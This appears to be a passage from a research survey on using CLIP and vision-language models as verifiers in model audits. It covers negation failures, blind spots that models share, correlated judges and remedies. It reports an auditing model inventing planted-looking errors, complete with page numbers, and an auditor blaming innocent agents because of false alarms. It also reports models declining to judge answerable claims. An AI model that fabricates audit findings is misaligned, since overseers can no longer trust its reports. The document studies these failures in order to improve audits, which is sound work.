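MultiMon found that CLIP makes errors with negation, number and space, and these errors become a problem when an audit uses CLIP as the verifier. The table shows scores from *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* for matching a picture to the right statement. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and the ranges cover five model sizes.

| Skill | Chance | OpenCLIP | GPT-4o | Best model tested |
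|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.0% | 11.5–13.2% | 22.2% | 64.7% |
| Spatial relations | 25.0% | 26.0–30.6% | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Counting | 11.1% | 43.4–64.1% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Before or after | 50.0% | 52.0–59.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

A verifier that scores below chance is worse than one that guesses, because it can reverse a finding. Suppose a classifier fails mostly on streets with no people. People appear in 30% of the images it gets wrong and 80% of those it gets right. A perfect yes-or-no verifier would give "a street with no people" an AUC of 0.75. If "no" doesn't change CLIP's vector for the description, CLIP scores the images as if the description were "a street with people", and the AUC is 0.25 even if CLIP recognises people perfectly. The audit would reject the correct description and might keep its opposite. Rewording the description as "an empty street" may avoid the problem.

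Spatial descriptions are more likely to get an AUC near 0.5, so VisDiff would usually discard them even when they are true. This is less clear for descriptions of number, because OpenCLIP counted well above chance, though the test pictures came from its own training data. A CLIP verifier may therefore verify some counts correctly, but it is unlikely to be reliable for descriptions like "more than six birds".

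Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training can't fully solve the problem. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that no CLIP-like vector space can represent basic content correctly and also handle negation, spatial relations or the pairing of attributes with objects. Their proof does not cover counting.

The argument starts from a picture of two objects. The picture's vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, so it must be a combination of the two. Adding vectors loses information about which attribute belongs to which object. If "red cube" is roughly red + cube, then a red cube with a blue ball has the same sum as a blue cube with a red ball. The proof applies to cosine similarity, which both VisDiff and Bias-to-Text use. It doesn't rule out recovering some of this information with another method.

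Switching to SigLIP may not fix this, since *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports similar trouble in a large SigLIP model. Vision-language models are much better at spatial relations and number, but GPT-4o also scored below chance on negation. GPT-4o is now an old model, and an auditor should test a newer one on negated descriptions before relying on it.

### Shared blindness in current models

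Leading models now answer most simple questions about images correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with images. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

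The researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed, so these error rates are probably higher than on ordinary images. But even a small verifier error rate can distort an audit of a good classifier. Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong, and a description fits 60 of those errors and no other images. A verifier that randomly misjudges 3% of images would mark about 59 errors and 297 correctly classified images as fitting. The classifier would appear to fail on 17% of the images that fit the description, when it actually fails on all of them.

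Random mistakes like these make a true pattern look weaker, but a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the subject model can hide a failure entirely. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four models from different companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. If one of them were the subject model and another judged its answer, the audit would record the misreading as correct.

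An earlier round of testing also showed that models from different developers can miss the same things. All eight models failed the same 16.0% of the 2,876 questions on every try, including 61.8% of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that models found easy, so these figures don't measure how often models share mistakes in everyday use.

Blind spots shared by the auditing model and the model it audits are most harmful when a model also supplies the correct answers, as in ProbeLLM. In an audit of Waterbirds, the labels come from another source, so the errors appear in the data even if the auditing model can't describe them.

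Leading models are not worse than people at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about spatial relations in real images, compared with 87.2% for people, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. A strong vision-language model is therefore a reasonable replacement for CLIP when a description concerns position.

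### Auditors of documents and records

Two experiments from September 2026 tested language models as auditors of other material. Neither involved describing a subject model's failures, so they are relevant to model audits only by analogy.

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in academic papers. Each paper contained a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". Gemini found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, and 18 of 30 in batches of three and seven papers. In six batches of eight, it found only 4 of 144.

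In those last batches, Gemini reported errors that weren't in the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers and supposed original wording for each. The invented phrases resembled the planted ones, so the false reports looked much like genuine ones.

Batch size alone probably doesn't explain the result, although Parekh and colleagues interpret it as a collapse at larger batch sizes. Gemini found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and adding one more should not have made such a difference. The researchers supplied the papers as web links, so Gemini may have failed to open them and written plausible reports anyway, a possibility they acknowledge. They also tested only one model, once at each batch size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that eight documents are too many, but it does show that an auditing model can produce a convincing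 report without having found the evidence.

A proposer that receives a broken image file or a truncated list of errors could do the same. Parekh and colleagues recommend having a program check that each reported phrase appears in the document. The same kind of check works for any examples the proposer cites, but not for a general failure description.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, studied a simulated supply chain in which six language-model agents each handled a step and filed a report. Only some episodes contained a fault. A separate model, Qwen3-30B, read the reports and either named a step as the source of a fault or reported that there was none. The table shows how often it named a step.

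| Model running the agents | Real fault | No fault, but an agent raised an alarm | No fault, all agents silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 0% |

With Claude's agents, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 62.6% of episodes with a false alarm, but named anyone in only 40.4% of episodes with a real fault. This pattern didn't appear with GPT-4.1 Mini's agents. The 62.6% comes from only 281 episodes, chosen because an agent had raised a false alarm. The 40.4% probably includes episodes in which no agent noticed the fault, which would make the comparison look worse for the auditor. Still, the auditor named nobody in the 7,996 fault-free episodes without an alarm, so its accusations depended heavily on what the agents had reported.

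Arslan then deleted one clause from the reports, the agent's guess about where the fault began. With GPT-4.1 Mini's agents, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% when the guess had been wrong and fell from 70.5% to 55.7% when it had been right. With Claude's agents, whose guesses were more often right, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

By analogy, a verifier should receive the description and the image, but not the proposer's argument for the description or the fact that the subject model got the image wrong. Hiding these should help most when most of the proposer's descriptions are wrong, which tends to happen when it writes dozens of candidates.

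### Remedies

Held-out tests and JANUS's decoys catch coincidences, but they miss errors that the auditing model repeats, such as reporting nonexistent TVs in new desk pictures as often as in old ones. To catch these errors, the held-out check has to use a different source of evidence, such as the images themselves. In Symbal's first stage, checking sentences against the photographs found 94.2% of the planted statements, while checking them against another model's captions found 85.0%.

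A verifier from another model family helps less than one might expect. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that k judges are worth is:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that using different model families did not remove the shared errors.

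Other evidence is more favourable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models from different companies overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. A second model family is therefore worth using, but its agreement shouldn't count as full confirmation. When a simple program can do the check, it is often a better choice than a second model, because its errors are unlikely to be the same as the first model's. For example, an edge detector confirmed VisDiff's finding about picture frames.

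Image edits can show whether a feature affects the subject model, which agreement between judges can't. But edits can also appear to confirm a feature the auditor invented. If the auditor asks an editing model to remove a TV that isn't there, it may remove the computer monitor instead. A change in the subject model's answer would then seem to support the false description. Control edits account for the general effect of editing, but a person or a model still has to check that each edit changed the right object.

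Arslan's experiment strongly supports allowing the auditor to report nothing. With a prompt stating that there might not be a fault, the auditor reported none in the silent, fault-free episodes. With an earlier prompt stating that there was a fault, it reported one in 62.3% of such episodes with one set of agents and 83.3% with the other. AuditBench's prompts make a similar claim, so anyone who reuses them on an ordinary model should expect false alarms.

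An auditor that is allowed to decline to decide may be too cautious and miss real faults. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged 293 claims from the same evidence, and every model declined to decide on some claims whose reference answer was "supported" or "refuted". Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model declined on 37 of these claims, and its 122-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, declining on 28. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the evidence wasn't always complete.

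Human review works best on small factual questions. People were unreliable when Johnson and colleagues asked them to describe a pattern in a detector's errors, but most people can tell whether a picture contains a handbag. An auditor can therefore have people check captions against the pictures before trusting any pattern in the captions. If a captioning model wrongly mentions a TV in 27% of its captions for desk pictures, a reviewer who checks 20 desk captions has a better than 99% chance of catching the error at least once. If the error rate is only 5%, the chance falls to 64%, and the reviewer would need to check about 60 captions to raise it to 95%.
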